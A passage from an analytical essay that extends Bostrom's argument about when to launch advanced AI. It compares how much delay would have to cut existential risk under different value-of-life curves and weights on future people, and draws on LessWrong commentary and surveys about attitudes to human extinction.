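The choice of curve changes the required cut in risk by a factor of less than three when future people get no weight, and by a factor of about 80 when they get full weight. A weight of 0.01 hardly changes the required cut on the linear curve, but reduces it by two-thirds on the saturating curve, because present people have so little to gain from haste there.

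We can also fix the cut and solve for the weight at which waiting starts to pay:

| Cut in risk from one year's delay | Linear | Power, γ = 0.26 | Saturating, τ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.2 points | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 points | Above 1 | 0.53 | 0.009 |

Suppose the risk is 2% and falls by a tenth each year, so waiting another year cuts it by 0.2 percentage points. Someone who counts every year of life equally should wait only if she gives a future person at least half the weight of a present one. Someone with the saturating curve should wait even if she gives a future person only 1/500 the weight of a present one.

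These weights depend on F, because the rule uses only the product of w and F. If 10^16 people are still to come, F is about 1.2 million, and a weight of 1 in 12,000 has the same effect as full weight in the table. If the value of all future lives levels off at 31 billion ordinary lives, as in the earlier example of a ceiling, F is about 4. Full weight then lowers the required cut only from 0.74 to 0.62 points on the linear curve, but from 0.28 to 0.034 points on the saturating one.

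### If future people also live for 1,400 years

So far, only present people have had long lives. That is an odd assumption, since a technology that stopped ageing would presumably stop it for later generations too. Here is the required cut at full weight if each of the 100 future people lives for 1,400 years:

| Curve | Value of a 1,400-year life (A) | Required cut, 73-year lives | Required cut, 1,400-year lives |
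|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 19.2 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Power, γ = 0.26 | 8.9 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| Saturating, τ = 40 | 1.19 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |

The required cut is about 80 times larger on the linear curve than on the saturating one when future lives are ordinary, but only six times larger when they are long. An ordinary future life is worth 1 on every curve, so the required cut is roughly proportional to E, which is about 100 times larger on the linear curve. When future lives are long, a curve that makes the extension more valuable also makes those lives more valuable. The required cut then depends on the share of a long life's value that comes after age 73, which is about 95% on the linear curve and 16% on the saturating one.

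This comparison fixes the number of future people, which gives them 19 times as many years in total. If the total number of years is fixed instead, only about five long lives are possible per present person. The required cut then returns to 0.12 points on the linear curve and rises to 0.022 points on the saturating curve.

### Do people now alive care about humanity's future?

The weight on future people could come from what present people want, as well as from a moral theory. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Bostrom's paper on the forum LessWrong that even if only existing people count, a total of QALYs leaves out things they want, such as a world they understand and a world that doesn't end.

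Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and a footnote in his paper allows for preferences about future generations. He answered that AI could help with the wish to understand the world by explaining it better. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside. But a living person's wish that humanity should survive is one of her own preferences, so that isn't a good reason to leave it out. It would be easy to include, since it just adds to what she loses if the launch fails.

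However, adding it may change less than Kulveit's objection suggests. Suppose the 33-year-old cares about humanity's survival exactly as much as about her own 40 remaining years. On the linear curve, the required cut falls only from 0.74 to 0.72 points, because 40 years is little compared with the additional 1,360 she stands to gain. It would fall much further only if she were also willing to give up centuries of the longer life for humanity's survival. On the saturating curve, the same concern lowers the required cut from 0.28 to 0.17 points.

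Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that people's concern for the future of humanity is strong, even if it isn't very coherent. He pointed out that people plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. He also expected almost any politician to call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died.

Matthew Barnett, another commenter, replied that almost every measure of this concern seems to show the opposite. He said that people discount the future in their own finances and have fewer children than ever, that political debate is mostly about people now alive, and that emissions keep rising despite decades of argument about the climate. Bostrom made a similar point about governments. He thought they act more to benefit current citizens than to treat all possible future people equally, since they spend far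 more on amenities than on nuclear waste and leave large debts to later generations.

Some of this evidence is weak. A couple who have one child instead of three have made a decision about their family, not about whether humanity should continue. Rising emissions are partly a problem of cooperation, because each country pays the full cost of its own cuts and gets only a share of the benefit. Bostrom's comparison counts against a weight of 1, but Habryka never claimed that people give future people that much weight. Habryka distinguished caring less about future people from being indifferent to extinction.

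Barnett accepted that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but said this concern would have to be very strong to override their interest in whether they get Alzheimer's disease or their parents die. He is right on the linear curve with 100 future lives per person, where a weight of 0.01 barely changes the result. The same weight changes the result a great deal on the saturating curve, or with 10^16 people still to come.

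Habryka also objected that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. He has a point if every year counts equally. A 1% chance of 1,360 extra years is worth 13.6 years on average, so people with 40 years left should have accepted a 25% risk of extinction for that chance. With τ = 40, they should have accepted only about 0.6%. Here diminishing returns rule out most of the reckless gambling even if future people have no weight.

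The forum reader who found the error in Bostrom's table of launch dates also asked how long people would wait if they gave up some life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Giving up 10% of the life expectancy they could have had delayed every launch date in the table by at least four years, and giving up half delayed every date by at least 28 years. For an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, a 10% sacrifice lengthens the wait from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 more years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

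In this model, accepting a 10% sacrifice to wait 11 years implies that humanity's future is worth about 35 ordinary lives for each present person. If there are 100 future lives per present person, each future life has a weight of 0.35. A weight of 0.1 would justify waiting a little over four years, and full weight would justify about 20. These figures use Bostrom's death rate; with a realistic one, the same sacrifice would allow a longer delay.

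### What surveys have found

Barnett also cited a survey, but it supports him less than he suggested. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Someone who chooses the second difference thinks extinction is uniquely bad.

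| Version of the question | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity's future would be very long and very good | 77% | 67% |

Barnett quoted the finding from the first version, that most people don't find extinction uniquely bad when asked without further prompts. The other versions suggest that many of them hadn't thought about the long term. Schubert and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and add that people focus on the immediate deaths. The second version, in which nobody dies, is close to Habryka's example of universal infertility. Fewer than half of its participants thought the last 20% made the larger difference, but they could still have thought universal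 infertility a catastrophe, as Habryka predicted.

The weight on future people that these answers imply depends on how two losses compare. Life extension isn't part of the question, so each present person who dies loses only R. When deaths go from none to 80%, the loss is 0.8R per present person. When they go from 80% to 100%, the loss is 0.2R plus the whole future, w · F, if humanity would otherwise recover. The second loss is greater if w · F is more than 0.6R, or about 0.33 of an ordinary life on the linear curve. With 100 future lives per present person, that requires a weight above 0.0033.

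Taken literally, the most common answer to the first version therefore gives future people almost no weight. But someone who finds extinction uniquely bad might give them a weight of 0.01 or 1, which lead to very different decisions about delay on the linear curve. To distinguish between these weights, researchers would need to ask how many present deaths people would accept to lower the risk of extinction by a given amount.

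*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five later studies in the United States and China. In three of them, between 66% and 70% of participants said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, between 21% and 27% said neither good nor bad, and the rest said good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. At least two of these reasons concern more than the years of life that present people would lose, which supports Kulveit and Habryka.

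Yet when American participants ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said it would have to be 30% for extinction to become the top priority. In China, the medians were 15% and 40%.

These rankings don't show that participants gave future people little weight. A 5% chance that everyone dies means about 400 million deaths on average, which is a strong reason to give extinction a high priority even if only present people count. Participants also thought something could be done, with 92% in one study saying that humanity could take steps to reduce the risk.

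The answers seem instead to be insensitive to the numbers. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some people how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question first lowered the median probability they required for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't significantly change how they ranked extinction against other issues. Training in expected value for 10 to 15 minutes didn't significantly change the ranking either.

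Surveys are direct evidence about w only if w represents what present people want. If w represents the moral claims of future people, most people surveyed could be wrong about it.

### Uncertainty between the two views

Someone who can't decide between the person-affecting and total views often doesn't need to, because on every curve in the tables both views favour another year of delay if it cuts the risk by more than 0.74 percentage points. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, both views therefore favour waiting until it is down to about 7%, and they differ only on how much further it should fall.

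Below that level, the simplest weight is one's confidence in the total view. A year of life for a person now alive has the same value on both views, so their values share a unit. Someone with 10% confidence in the total view and 90% in the person-affecting view therefore gives future people a weight of w = 0.1 when she calculates expected value. On the linear curve with 100 future lives per person, she should require a cut of 0.49 points.

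If the future is large enough, even a little confidence in the total view can decide the verdict. With 10^16 people still to come, 1% confidence lowers the required cut in risk on the linear curve to about a thousandth of a percentage point. The method is therefore open to the same charge of fanaticism as the linear view of value.

She could instead rescale the two views so that extinction is equally bad on both. The required cut is then the average of the two views' answers, weighted by her confidence in each. If she is evenly split, this gives 0.43 points on the linear curve, compared with 0.20 when the views share a unit. On the saturating curve it gives 0.14 instead of 0.003. With an even split, her answer can't fall below half of the person-affecting one, however large the future is.

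This method has a drawback that Moorhouse and MacAskill noted in a similar case. If she learned that the future could be a thousand times larger, her answer would hardly change. The method also gives up the natural unit that the two views share. Keeping that unit therefore seems better here, but anyone who does so needs to either accept how much a small probability of the total view can matter or put a limit on the value of the future.

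Bostrom mentioned a third approach, a "moral parliament", in which the person-affecting view would be one caucus among several. Each view would get delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's confidence in it, and the delegates would bargain over policy. Those for present people mainly want to prevent deaths during the wait, and those for future people mainly want a low risk at launch. They could agree to wait longer and spend heavily on medicine in the meantime. If that medicine halved the death rate, it would also halve the cut in risk needed to justify the wait, whatever the weight on future people and whichever curve for the value of longer life is right.
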